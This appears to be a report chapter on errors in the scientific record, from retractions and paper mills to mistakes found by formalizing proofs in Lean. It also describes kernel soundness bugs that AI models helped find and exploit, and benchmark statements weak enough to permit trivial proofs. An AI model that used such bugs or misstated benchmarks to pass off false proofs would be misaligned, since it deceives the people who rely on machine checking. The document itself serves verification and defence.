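Cochrane, which has published more than 9,500 systematic reviews, now routinely checks them for retracted studies. Retraction Watch's *New system for flagging retracted papers finds scores of them in Cochrane reviews* (2026) reports the first results. The system compares the list of retracted papers with the studies in each review, which a computer can do quickly. Cochrane notes that it is much harder to determine whether removing a study would meaningfully change a review's conclusions, and has developed a framework for making these judgments consistently.

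### Retracted papers in patents

Patents are even harder to correct. In a 2026 study, Hana Kim of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology found 401 US patents that cite retracted papers, among 136,162 that cite any scientific paper. Retraction Watch's *Just over 400 U.S. patents contain citations to retracted scientific papers* reports that journals retracted the papers after the patent was granted in 114 cases, during its examination in 92, and apparently before the application in the other 195.

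Several readers of that article, including an inventor with more than a hundred patents, objected that this is not a problem. Applicants must disclose all the earlier work they know of that bears on their invention, including retracted work, and citing a paper does not mean relying on it. This is a good objection to the figure of 401. But Kim also examined 39 influential patents from the group more closely and judged that 19 relied substantially on the retracted paper. Because she chose influential patents, the proportion may be different for the rest.

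The United States has no procedure for retracting a patent. A judge can declare one invalid, but its text stays available. The patent office can attach a certificate of correction, but few people see it and it doesn't change the text. Janet Freilich, a law professor at Boston University, considers this a problem because governments publish patents partly so that other inventors can learn from them.

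### What retraction counts leave out

Misconduct accounted for 60 percent of retractions as of April 2026, according to Bradford's *Rising Retraction Rates*. The delays in this section therefore reflect the time needed to expose and punish cheating at least as much as the time needed to find honest mistakes.

Most honest errors probably never lead to a retraction. Venturini and colleagues found that journals have retracted about 0.12 percent of the papers published in 2021, whereas Bergman found serious errors in a third of the mathematics papers he reviewed. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since ring theory isn't typical of science and an author can often repair a faulty proof with a correction. But the second figure is nearly 300 times the first, and those differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

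The number of retractions also depends on how willing a publisher is to retract. Hindawi's retraction rate is about 80 times Elsevier's, largely because Hindawi retracted thousands of papers after Wiley bought the company and investigated them. ACM, a society of computer scientists, calls its threshold for retraction "extremely high". Its first retraction in the database dates from 2020, and 98 percent of its retractions come from one incident. Oppenlaender points out that ACM also keeps an archive of removed works that outsiders can't inspect, so the public record may be incomplete.

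The share of papers that journals retract has doubled about every 5.6 years, but Venturini and colleagues can't tell how much of this comes from more misconduct and how much from better detection. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, compares better detection to cancer screening, which makes a disease look more common because doctors find more cases. He and the cancer researcher Jennifer Byrne see the rise as good news and think journals should probably retract more.

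The immunologist Mark Hanson disagrees. He told Bradford that scientists move on from bad studies, that an editorial note would be enough, and that retractions don't "do all that much". The citation figures partly support him. But Cochrane's system can flag a study automatically only if a journal has formally retracted it.

### Paper mills

A *paper mill* is a business that produces papers with fabricated or stolen data and sells authorship to researchers who need publications for their careers. It adds errors to accepted knowledge, whereas the opponents discussed so far search for existing ones.

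Byrne discovered the problem through cancer papers that had remarkably similar structures but were allegedly by unrelated authors at different institutions. All claimed that the same gene played a part in several cancers. Her group now studies papers that refer to cell lines that don't exist. Scientists who trust such papers can waste months trying to repeat experiments that nobody did.

Journals retracted 6,330 paper-mill articles in the health and basic life sciences between 2016 and 2025, about a fifth of all retractions in those fields. This is a minimum, because it includes only papers that somebody caught and labelled as the mills' work. According to Retraction Watch, a 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* found that organized fraud was growing faster than the measures against it. Oransky expects AI that can write papers to make the problem worse.

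Planted errors are likely to be harder to find than honest ones of the same size. An honest author doesn't know where the mistake is and has no reason to disguise it, while a paper mill knows what editors and their software look for and can adapt. For example, some fraudulent papers contain "tortured phrases", odd machine-made paraphrases intended to get copied text past plagiarism detectors. Investigators now use these phrases to recognize such papers. But mills mass-produce papers, and those made from one template share its faults. Once investigators recognize a pattern, they can find hundreds of papers at a time, which is one reason retractions come in waves.

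A paper mill makes its money when a paper is published, whether or not anyone believes the result. It does best with dull papers that attract no attention. These papers can still do harm because systematic reviewers deliberately search for every trial on their question, including obscure ones. At least 172 of the 1,330 retracted trials in the VITALITY study came from paper mills.

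## Finding errors by formalizing proofs

Referees mostly check the steps of a proof that look difficult, so errors survive in steps that look easy. A proof assistant checks every step to the same standard.

### A proof that assumes a minimum exists

Suppose someone claims that if a continuous function f has only positive values, then some positive number m is less than or equal to all of them. Their two-line proof lets m be the smallest value of f. Since every value of f is positive, m is positive, and by definition no value of f is smaller than m.

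The claim is false. The function 2⁻ˣ is continuous and always positive, but it halves whenever x grows by one, so it eventually drops below any positive number. It has no smallest value, and the proof's error was to assume one.

To check the claim in Lean, a user starts by writing the statement:

```
theorem positive_bound (f : ℝ → ℝ) (hf : Continuous f)
    (hpos : ∀ x, 0 < f x) : ∃ m > 0, ∀ x, m ≤ f x
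```

The symbol ∀ means "for all" and ∃ means "there exists". Lean correctly accepts this as a meaningful statement. But to formalize "let m be the smallest value", the user needs a theorem that a smallest value exists. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, contains one, but it requires f to be defined on a *compact* set, such as an interval that includes both its endpoints. The entire number line is not compact, so the user cannot meet this condition and gets stuck at the faulty step.

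The obvious repair is to restrict the claim to a closed interval from a to b. Mathlib's theorem also requires the set to contain at least one point, so the user must handle the case where a is larger than b separately. The claim is trivially true in that case, and few authors would think to mention it.

### From a paper to a checked proof

A real project involves the same work on a much larger scale:

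1. **Definitions.** The formalizer defines every object in the paper that the library does not already contain. Kevin Buzzard (2026), in *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, notes that the natural numbers take a couple of lines, whereas Riemannian manifolds, a kind of curved space, took many months of thought and review. Buzzard leads a project at Imperial College London to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem.
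2. **Statements.** The formalizer writes out each theorem with all its assumptions, including those the author made pages earlier and never repeated.
3. **Proofs.** The formalizer breaks each argument into small lemmas and proves them. Lean accepts the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so people can work on later parts before finishing earlier ones.
4. **Checking.** The kernel checks every step. The user then asks Lean which axioms the theorem depends on, which reveals any "sorry" that somebody forgot to replace.

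Errors in the source usually come to light in the third step, when a lemma turns out to be impossible to prove. But a failed attempt is ambiguous. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FORMATHEORIA*, describe an AI workflow that formalizes theories scattered over many books and papers, and they warn that a mistake in the source can look just like a bad translation or a missing earlier result. Somebody, or some program, has to go back to the source and work out which it is. (A bad translation can also go unnoticed, if it happens to be provable.)

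### Roby's lemma

In 1965 Norbert Roby published a construction that lets algebraists use something like xⁿ/n! even where they cannot divide by n!. In arithmetic modulo 3, for instance, 3! = 6 counts as zero, so x³/3! makes no sense. Algebraists instead use *divided powers*, a family of functions γₙ that obey the same rules as xⁿ/n!. One of the rules is

γₘ(x) × γₙ(x) = (m+n)!/(m! n!) × γₘ₊ₙ(x),

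in which the fraction is always a whole number.

Roby started with a module M, a collection of objects that can be added together and multiplied by the elements of a number system R. From it he built the most general algebra with divided powers, written Γ_R(M). Part of his proof moves from R to another number system S. Writing S ⊗ M for M with its multipliers extended from R to S, the correct rule is

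S ⊗ Γ_R(M) ≅ Γ_S(S ⊗ M),

where ≅ means that the two sides have the same structure. Roby had proved this himself in 1963. But as Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández (2025), in *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra*, explain, he misquoted it in the proof of his Lemma 8. He wrote Γ_S(M) on the right, forgetting to extend M.

A simple case shows that this matters. Let R be the real numbers, and let S and M both be the complex numbers. M is two-dimensional over the reals, so the left side amounts to polynomials in two variables. But M is one-dimensional over the complex numbers, so Roby's version of the right side gives polynomials in only one.

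Antoine Chambert-Loir found the error in 2024 while translating this material for Buzzard's project, according to New Scientist's *Mathematicians found – and fixed – an error in a 60-year-old proof*. Buzzard wrote in December 2024 that the lemma "seems to be false". The error had lasted about 59 years, counting from 1965, the date Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández give for Roby's paper. Bernstein dates the paper to 1976.

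Pierre Berthelot used Roby's construction in the 1970s to develop crystalline cohomology, which became one of the tools in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The construction is also used to build a ring that lets number theorists compare cohomology theories. Most mathematicians who use divided powers treat them as a black box, and the full details run to more than 100 pages, so they had little reason to reread Lemma 8.

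The construction works anyway. Roby published another proof in 1968, and Berthelot and Arthur Ogus sketched a third in an appendix to their 1978 book. The appendix also has errors, according to Buzzard, but its main idea is sound. It starts by allowing fractions, so that xⁿ/n! is defined by ordinary division. It then shows that the divided powers stay within a smaller algebra built from polynomials with whole-number coefficients. Every other case comes from one of these by setting some elements equal, so the last step is to check that doing this is consistent with the rules for divided powers.

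Chambert-Loir and María Inés de Frutos-Fernández followed the same plan in Lean. Their earlier paper, *A Formalization of Divided Powers in Lean* (2025), covers the basic rules. By December 2025 they had written about 10,500 more lines but were still assuming one of the theorems they needed. Much of the work went into what the logician Andrej Bauer calls "invisible mathematics", the steps that authors leave out to keep a text readable. Roby sometimes put an equals sign between two objects that only have the same structure. This is normal and usually harmless, but it makes a slip like the one in Lemma 8 harder to see.

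Fermat's Last Theorem no longer depends on any of these papers. Later in 2026, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced a complete Lean proof by Anthropic's AI model Claude. Buzzard said the proof makes "no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics", so it includes a proof of every result about divided powers that it uses.

### A false theorem in physics

Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, shows that a theorem in a well-known physics paper is false. Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel published the theorem in 2006. It concerns the two Higgs doublet model, a popular extension of the Standard Model of particle physics with two Higgs fields of the usual kind instead of one. The theorem was meant to give the conditions under which the model is *stable*, meaning that its potential energy cannot fall without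 limit.

The state of the two fields can be described by a size K, which is at least zero, and a vector k = (k₁, k₂, k₃) of length at most 1, which works roughly like a direction. The energy is then

V = K × J₂(k) + K² × J₄(k),

where J₂ and J₄ depend on the model's parameters. The 2006 paper claimed that the model is stable exactly when, for every k, either J₄ is positive, or J₄ is zero and J₂ is not negative.

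Stability requires one lower limit on the energy that works for all k at once. The reasoning sounds right because, if J₄ is positive, the energy for a fixed k is a parabola in K that opens upwards, so it has a lowest point. But when J₂ is negative, that point is at −J₂²/(4J₄), which may fall without limit as k varies. As in the invented example, a lower limit for each case does not provide one for all of them.

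Tooby-Smith's counterexample has J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². It meets the 2006 condition, because J₄ is zero only when k₁ = 1. The length of k is at most 1, so k₂ must then be zero, and therefore J₂ is zero as well. Now move slightly away from that point, to k₁ = 1 − ε and k₂ = −√(2ε − ε²). The lowest energy there is

−(2ε − ε²)/(4ε²) = 1/4 − 1/(2ε).

For ε = 0.01 this is about −50, and for ε = 0.0001 it is about −5,000. The energy has no lower limit.

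Tooby-Smith also proved a correct condition. There must be a single number c such that, for every k, J₄ is not negative and J₂² ≤ 4cJ₄ wherever J₂ is negative.

Tooby-Smith expects the error to have little effect on later research, since many physicists look only at the J₄ part of the energy when they discuss stability, and the error does not affect that part. The 2006 condition is also correct whenever J₄ is positive for every k. The possible values of k form a compact set, so J₄ then has a positive minimum, which gives the energy a lower limit that holds for every k. The theorem can fail only in borderline cases where J₄ reaches zero. Tests with random parameters would almost certainly miss these cases, but his example uses simple values such as 0, 2 and −2, which a physicist might well choose on purpose.

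The error lasted twenty years in a paper that physicists treat as a standard reference. Tooby-Smith picked the paper for what he calls a "tick-box exercise", because it was mathematical in style and seemed likely to be right. As far as he knows, this is the first non-trivial error that formalization has found in a physics paper. The paper was also one of the first research papers in physics that anyone had tried to formalize, and he draws the "worrying extrapolation" that there are many more such errors. That is plausible, but one error in a handful of papers gives only a very rough idea of the rate, and an earlier formalization in quantum information found only minor imprecisions.

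### The longest proof in mathematics

In mathematics, a group is a collection of symmetries that can be combined and reversed, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification of finite simple groups is the theorem that each one belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages.

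People had doubted the proof before, with reason. Nie and colleagues recall that one large case, the "quasithin" groups, remained open for more than two decades after mathematicians announced the classification, until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith settled it in two volumes. Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon later filled in another case that the proof had left out.

In October 2026, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* announced a complete Lean proof. Staff at Axiom Math, an AI company, had directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce the proof, which was 43.1 million lines long. Most of the problems they found in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing conditions. They also had to resolve 34 "noteworthy deviations" from the published record. Two days later, according to Bernstein, Axiom gave counterexamples to more than 30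 published claims.

The most substantial problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Group theorists often identify a simple group by choosing an involution, an element that cancels itself when applied twice, and studying the elements that commute with it. This works less well if those elements include a certain kind of subgroup of odd order. Roughly speaking, the theorem says which simple groups can cause this difficulty, so that the rest of the classification can deal with them. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a flaw in a published argument for the theorem. Their proof takes a different route, so the classification does not depend on the flawed argument.

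Thirty-four deviations in 15,000 pages is about one every 440 pages. Even if each was in a different article, they would affect fewer than 7 percent of the articles, far below the third of papers in which Bergman found errors. The comparison is loose because Lamport counted any incorrect statement that the author had believed, whereas Axiom left minor problems out of the 34, and because group theorists had already spent decades repairing this proof.

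The classification was right, but anyone who used one of the refuted claims for another purpose may still have a false result in their work. Axiom promised to publish its full list of corrections, which may be more useful to group theorists than the 43 million lines.

### A classification of defects

Nie and colleagues had meanwhile formalized several major parts of the classification, including the odd order theorem (every simple group of odd order is cyclic). Their paper is useful for its examples and how it sorts them. They label an error in a definition or theorem statement DEF1, and an error in a proof DEF2. MAL1 and MAL2 are misalignments, where each source may be correct but the sources don't fit together. In MAL1, two sources define the same thing in different but equivalent ways. In MAL2, two sources use one name for different things, and a later source treats them as the same. Translation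 mistakes by the AI have separate labels.

| Source | Problem | Class | Who resolved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Glauberman's book; Peterfalvi's book | Both print the same wrong letter in a definition, naming a group M instead of its subgroup H | DEF1 | People, after the AI got stuck |
| Peterfalvi's book | A lemma omits the condition that a certain number is odd | DEF1 | AI |
| Huppert's textbook | A list of subgroups has a divisor in the wrong place | DEF1 | People, after the AI found counterexamples |
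| Higman's paper | A numbered list in a proof runs one item too far | DEF2 | AI |
| Bender and Glauberman; Peterfalvi | One definition says "each complement", the other "a complement" | MAL1 | AI, by proving them equivalent |

Bertram Huppert's textbook lists the subgroups of certain finite groups, one group for each prime power pᶠ. Some of these subgroups combine a part with pᵐ elements and a cyclic part with t elements. According to the book, t must divide both (pᵐ − 1)/d and pᶠ − 1, where d is 2 if p is odd and 1 otherwise. In fact, t must divide both pᵐ − 1 and (pᶠ − 1)/d.

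Take p = 3, f = 2 and m = 1, so that d = 2. The printed rule requires t to divide 1, which leaves only t = 1. The correct rule requires t to divide 2 and 4, so t can also be 2. The group has 360 elements and contains a copy of the group of six symmetries of a triangle, which the printed rule leaves out.

DEF1 errors are generally more dangerous than DEF2 errors, because people reuse the statements of theorems far more often than the proofs. A reader who needs a list of subgroups will copy Huppert's conditions without rereading the proof. Peterfalvi's missing condition does no harm in his own book, since the number is odd where he uses the lemma, but someone who quotes the lemma elsewhere could apply it when the number is even.

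The wrong letter appears in both of the main books on the odd order theorem, so a reader who checked one definition against the other would have found that they agreed. This shows again how little a comparison of sources can prove. Georges Gonthier's team had formalized the theorem by 2012, working from the same two books, and may well have noticed the mistake. If so, the correction was not prominent enough to save Nie and colleagues from having to find it again.

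AI could make this problem worse. When Nie and colleagues' workflow corrects a source by itself, it records the correction only in its execution logs. The researchers searched the logs afterwards and say they may have missed some cases. An AI system can therefore find and repair an error while the printed version stays wrong and nobody knows.

### How far the record can be trusted

In these cases, most defects were small and the main theorems were correct, with the clear exception of the 2006 physics theorem. The classification, Fermat's Last Theorem, the odd order theorem and Roby's main result are all correct. This fits Gwern's view that mathematicians usually get the result right even when the proof is wrong. The false statements were mostly supporting lemmas and secondary claims, where authors and readers had probably taken less care.

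But nobody chose these works at random. Buzzard says that formalizers have always picked impressive-looking targets that their tools can handle, and that AI companies do the same because they need to show that their software works. Until recently this mostly meant long proofs about simple objects, such as finite groups, spheres and maps. Such famous proofs have had many expert readers, so they should contain fewer serious errors than ordinary papers. Buzzard says of Fermat's Last Theorem that "everyone knows the proof is fine".

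There is also a bias in the other direction. A formalization that uncovers a false theorem makes a better story than one that finds no errors, so it is more likely to become known. But a project that ran into an error it could not repair might stop, which would make the sources of published formalizations look more reliable than they should. Measuring the net effect would require formalizing a random sample of ordinary papers, which used to take far too much work.

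### The cost of formalization

People carried out the first three projects in the table, and AI did most of the work in the others. The figures come from Nie and colleagues, Buzzard, Anthropic and Axiom.

| Project | Time | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Odd order theorem | 6 years | 150,000, with libraries |
| Kepler conjecture on stacking spheres | 11 years, about 20 work-years | 500,000 |
| Liquid Tensor Experiment, a recent research theorem | 18 months | 90,000 |
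| Major parts of the classification, by Nie and colleagues | 7 months | 994,000 |
| A 700-page textbook on combinatorics | 1 week | 130,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days | 13 million |
| The whole classification | 24 days | 43.1 million |

Line counts are a poor measure of how much mathematics a project contains. For the odd order theorem alone, the AI version has 626,021 lines, about fifteen times as many as the human version's 40,549. Human formalizers write compact code that other people can reuse, while AI agents produce many small helper lemmas. This difference matters for a library that people have to maintain, but much less to someone who only wants to know whether a paper is right.

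The textbook is one of the few formalization projects with a published price. Meta spent $100,000, or about $140 a page, to formalize it with 13,000 AI agents. A Beijing group paid $2,000 to formalize two research-level lemmas in four days. At the textbook's price per page, the original 15,000 pages of the classification would cost about $2 million to formalize, though research papers are harder to formalize than textbooks. If a work-year costs $100,000, the Kepler project, which formalized a single theorem, also cost about $2 million.

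AI has finished several formalization projects before the people working on them could. Sidharth Hariharan, Maryna Viazovska and others had spent about two years formalizing Viazovska's proof of the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions when the company Math, Inc. completed the work with AI. For the proof in 24 dimensions, the company gave its system only the paper, according to Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*. Hariharan's group had meant part of the project to become a student's thesis.

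In April 2026 Buzzard could see no path to formalizing all of Fermat's Last Theorem by 2029. He thought the main obstacle was definitions. He had asked an AI to define Hilbert modular forms, which his proof needs, and it got them wrong twice and nearly right the third time. Claude completed the formalization before the end of the year. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant for the task, compiled the code himself, and that he thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. Few people doubted the theorem, so it was never a promising place to look for errors. The same effort would probably find more in papers that only a few people have read.

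Formalization has become easier for attackers as well. A thief could have an AI formalize the security proof of a widely used encryption method, see which steps the AI can't prove, and look for an attack there. Inoue and Minematsu broke OCB2 in much the same way, by trying and failing to repair a gap in its proof.

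## What a machine-checked proof can still get wrong

Nobody is going to read all 13 million lines of Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so people who rely on the proof are relying on Lean. That means trusting four things:

- The kernel rejects every invalid proof.
- The software and hardware around the kernel pass it the right proof, run it correctly and display the right result.
- The axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, do not contradict one another.
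- The formal statement means what people think it means.

A failure of any of the first three can make every statement provable, because anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose Lean accepts proofs of both P and "not P". From P, we can derive "P or Q" for any statement Q. Combining this with "not P" proves Q. An obscure false result about data types can therefore yield a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, of its negation, or of the security of a cipher. An unfaithful statement does more limited damage, since it misleads only people who use that theorem.

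Lean's three standard axioms are the least worrying source of error. Work by Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent exactly if ordinary set theory stays consistent after adding infinitely many "inaccessible" cardinals, a kind of very large infinity. Set theorists have worked with such cardinals for about a century without finding a contradiction.

### Levels of checking

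How carefully to check a proof depends on whether its author might cheat. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or try to mislead the user. It puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious category. It then describes four levels of checking, each of which adds to the one before:

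| Check | What it adds | What users must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Blue double tick in the editor | Catches an unfinished proof of this theorem, and honest bugs in the tools that build proofs | The imported theorems and axioms |
| List of axioms used | Catches unfinished proofs and extra axioms anywhere the theorem depends on them | The honesty of the libraries' authors |
| lean4checker | Runs the stored proofs through the kernel again, which catches theorems that bypassed it | That no library author is a cunning attacker |
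| comparator | Compares the theorem with a trusted statement, and can use several kernels | The trusted statement, comparator itself, and that the kernels have no fault in common |

The user of comparator first writes the theorem's statement, without a proof, in a trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment where hostile code should do no harm. It then checks that the submitted statement matches the trusted one, including every definition behind it, and passes the proof to the kernels. For possibly malicious proofs, the manual recommends a strict setting that uses several independently written kernels.

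### Rocq in March, Lean in July

HOL Light, Isabelle, Mizar and Rocq have all had soundness bugs in some past version. Paulson, who created Isabelle, wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that for all he knew "a new and monstrous bug" would turn up the next day. People used to come across these bugs slowly, but in 2026 AI models started to find them quickly. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 found proofs of falsehood in Rocq during an experiment.

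On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel ran a check on ordinary definitions and theorems but failed to run it on one other kind of definition. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not put people who used comparator at risk.

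Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. From 6, the sequence is 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Kumar made the disproof with AI assistance, and it contained no gaps that Lean could detect. It also passed nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language.

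The fault was in how Lean's kernel handled certain data types that refer to themselves inside another type. The kernel generated a simplified version of the definition and checked only that, so anything dropped in the simplification could be nonsense. In their postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers call this an implementation bug and say that the underlying logic is fine.

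Nanoda did inspect the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but the version used on Kumar's proof had an unrelated bug and failed to verify a type name there. It therefore wrongly accepted the expression that Kumar's proof put in that spot. Jeremy Chen had independently reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was available a week before anyone reported the Lean bug.

Using two checkers protects much better against accidental errors than against deliberate attacks. Suppose each checker misses one honest mistake in a thousand. If their faults are independent, both will miss about one in a million. But an attacker can deliberately write a proof that triggers a fault in each checker, even if the two checkers have no fault in common.

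Kiran Gopinathan identified the Lean bug on 28 July, three days after the disproof appeared, by reducing it to a short proof of falsehood. The developers had a fix an hour after his report, and the patched version is dated the same day. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warned that an attacker could exploit the bug even against people who used comparator, and urged anyone who might receive malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

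The bug was much older than the disproof. *Test "nested-unused-param"*, on the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that compares proof checkers, shows that the official kernel of version 4.28.0 also has the bug. Lean's developers were working on version 4.31 by 11 April, so the bug had existed for at least three and a half months, and possibly for years. Ordinary users were unlikely to encounter it, because the part of Lean that processes normal input catches the malformed expression before it reaches the kernel. Only a program that sends definitions directly to the kernel can bypass this check.

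Kumar was not trying to deceive anyone for long. According to *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he used the bug "cheekily" to launch his company, which uses Candle, a proof checker he co-wrote that has its own proof of correctness. Anyone who reviewed the disproof, including Claude, could see that it was a cheat. The post's author has bet that within a year a false proof of this kind will get past both human and AI reviewers.

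Kumar thinks the two faults came to light at almost the same time by coincidence, though he can't rule out that his AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed Lean's fix, suggested instead that models strong enough to find such bugs had just become available, and events over the following weeks supported his explanation.

### The bugs that followed

After the Collatz episode, Lean's developers searched the kernel for more bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated 10 August, lists twelve resulting changes. Five fix definite soundness bugs, including the two from July, and most of the others add precautionary checks. Apart from the Collatz bug, one of the five could affect people who used comparator without an outside checker.

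Another batch of bugs followed eleven days later, described in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026). One was in the kernel's test of whether an expression is a proposition, something that can be true or false. The test returned "no" for some malformed expressions that the kernel should have rejected, and this was enough to derive a contradiction. Nanoda accepted the same bogus proof. The developers had to fix the bug twice because another part of the kernel contained a copy of the faulty code.

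Another bug involved how Lean's kernel decides whether two expressions mean the same thing. Its test never wrongly equates two expressions, but it sometimes fails to recognize that they are equal, so it can confirm that A equals B and B equals C but not that A equals C. To save time, the kernel grouped together expressions it had found equal, so its answer about A and C could depend on what it had compared earlier. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the problem using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then produced two exploits. Nanoda caught both. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* shows that the official kernel accepted an invalid proof of this type in every version tested from 4.28.0 to 4.33.0.

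The same release fixed two problems in the software that Lean's kernel runs on. A counter that tracks memory could overflow on machines with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, and someone could use the resulting corruption to prove a false statement. Lean's official Linux version also relied on an old arithmetic library with bugs that could produce wrong results in rare cases. The first problem did not affect Nanoda, which does not use Lean's memory system. Kernels that do not use that arithmetic library would catch errors from the second.

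That makes at least eight soundness bugs in a month, but there is good evidence that they did not corrupt ordinary mathematics. According to the Lean Kernel Arena, the repaired official kernel and nanoda both still accepted all of Mathlib in late November. If a Mathlib proof had depended on one of these bugs, the repaired kernels should have rejected it.

### Fermat in the margin

In September the security firm Trail of Bits produced a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, with blue ticks. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the fault this time was in Lean's compiler-related code, not the kernel. The firm had found the problem while trying out a code review method with GPT-5.6.

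Lean can establish the result of a calculation in two ways. Its kernel can work through the definitions step by step, which is slow, or Lean can compile the calculation to machine code, run it, and accept the answer as a new axiom. For one function that cuts a piece out of a text, the logical definition and the separate compiled version disagreed on an extreme input. One gave an empty text and the other gave the entire original. Accepting both answers creates a contradiction, from which Lean can prove any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

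Lean's developers merged a fix for the more dangerous part, which involved unsafe use of memory, about three hours after the report. The remaining disagreement took five days to resolve. The blue ticks were the only check the proof passed. Anyone who followed the manual would have noticed the trick, because its list of axioms includes an extra one for the compiled calculation. External checkers can't verify such a proof because they have no access to Lean's compiler.

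### A correct proof of an easier problem

Even a perfect kernel can't tell whether a formal statement expresses the intended problem. Consider this well-known puzzle: find positive whole numbers x, y and z such that

x/(y + z) + y/(x + z) + z/(x + y) = 4.

It looks like a school exercise, but the numbers in the smallest solution are about 80 digits long, and finding them takes the theory of elliptic curves. Here is a natural attempt to state in Lean that a solution exists:

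```
theorem puzzle : ∃ x y z : ℕ, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 0 < z ∧
    x / (y + z) + y / (x + z) + z / (x + y) = 4
```

The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Lean rounds down when it divides one natural number by another. So x = 8, y = 1, z = 1 is a solution, because 8/2 is 4 and each 1/9 rounds down to 0. The exact sum is 4 and two ninths. Lean would correctly accept this proof, because the formal statement is true. To state the intended problem, the author has to tell Lean to treat the numbers as fractions before dividing.

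Every operation in Lean must return a result for every input, so Lean sets some results by convention. In the natural numbers, 2 − 3 and 2/0 both equal 0. These conventions are convenient for people who know them, but easy to overlook in a statement that otherwise looks exactly like the textbook version.

A formal statement can also be easier to prove than the original problem because it omits part of it. A competition question may ask for a proof of an inequality and for all the cases where the two sides are equal, while the formal version includes only the inequality. In the worst case, the assumptions contradict each other, and the theorem is true only because no case satisfies them.

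### An audit of five benchmarks

Developers of AI provers measure progress on benchmarks, which are collections of problems already stated in Lean. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for defects in five of these. They wrote programs that search for known hazards, such as a division with no guarantee that the denominator is nonzero, and ran them on 13 versions of the benchmarks with 10,318 entries in total. The programs reported 4,833 findings, of which 398 had a certificate that a computer could check, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem.

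The totals count some problems several times, because many of the 13 versions are copies or revisions of each other. The table shows one version of each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Problems | Findings | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| miniF2F, Lean 4 version by Kaiyu Yang | 488 | 135 | 6 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

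Most uncertified findings are warnings about something that may be harmless. Half of the 398 certified findings come from ProverBench declaring problems as axioms, which would let a prover "solve" a problem by citing it. This is a serious flaw in a test, but it doesn't mean the statements themselves are wrong. In FormalMath, at most about 2.5 percent of the problems have a certified defect, but the true share of bad statements could be much higher, since the programs can't detect a missing part of the question or a misunderstood definition.

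Some problems were wrong before anyone translated them into Lean. One in ProverBench asks for the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. With u = y − 2x, the equation becomes u² − 3x² = 1, and the standard solution is u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. The benchmark's informal text swaps x and u. Its Lean version repeats the mistake and also omits the definition of u.

Defects in problem statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two provers on 20 problems with certified defects. Neither solved any, because the statements were impossible to prove. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. In contrast, repairing ProofNet's weakened statements lowered the provers' scores. The two effects can partly cancel, which makes an overall score look more trustworthy than it is.

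The clearest case of a prover benefiting from a misstated problem involves one of the hundreds of open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Harmonic's AI system Aristotle solved Problem 124 by itself, but the Lean version was weaker than what Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. Aristotle searched for any proof of the statement it had, and the easiest one happened to rely on the mistake. There's no sign that it was looking for a loophole. Similar work turned up a missing assumption in Problem 56 and the wrong variable in a condition of Problem 480.

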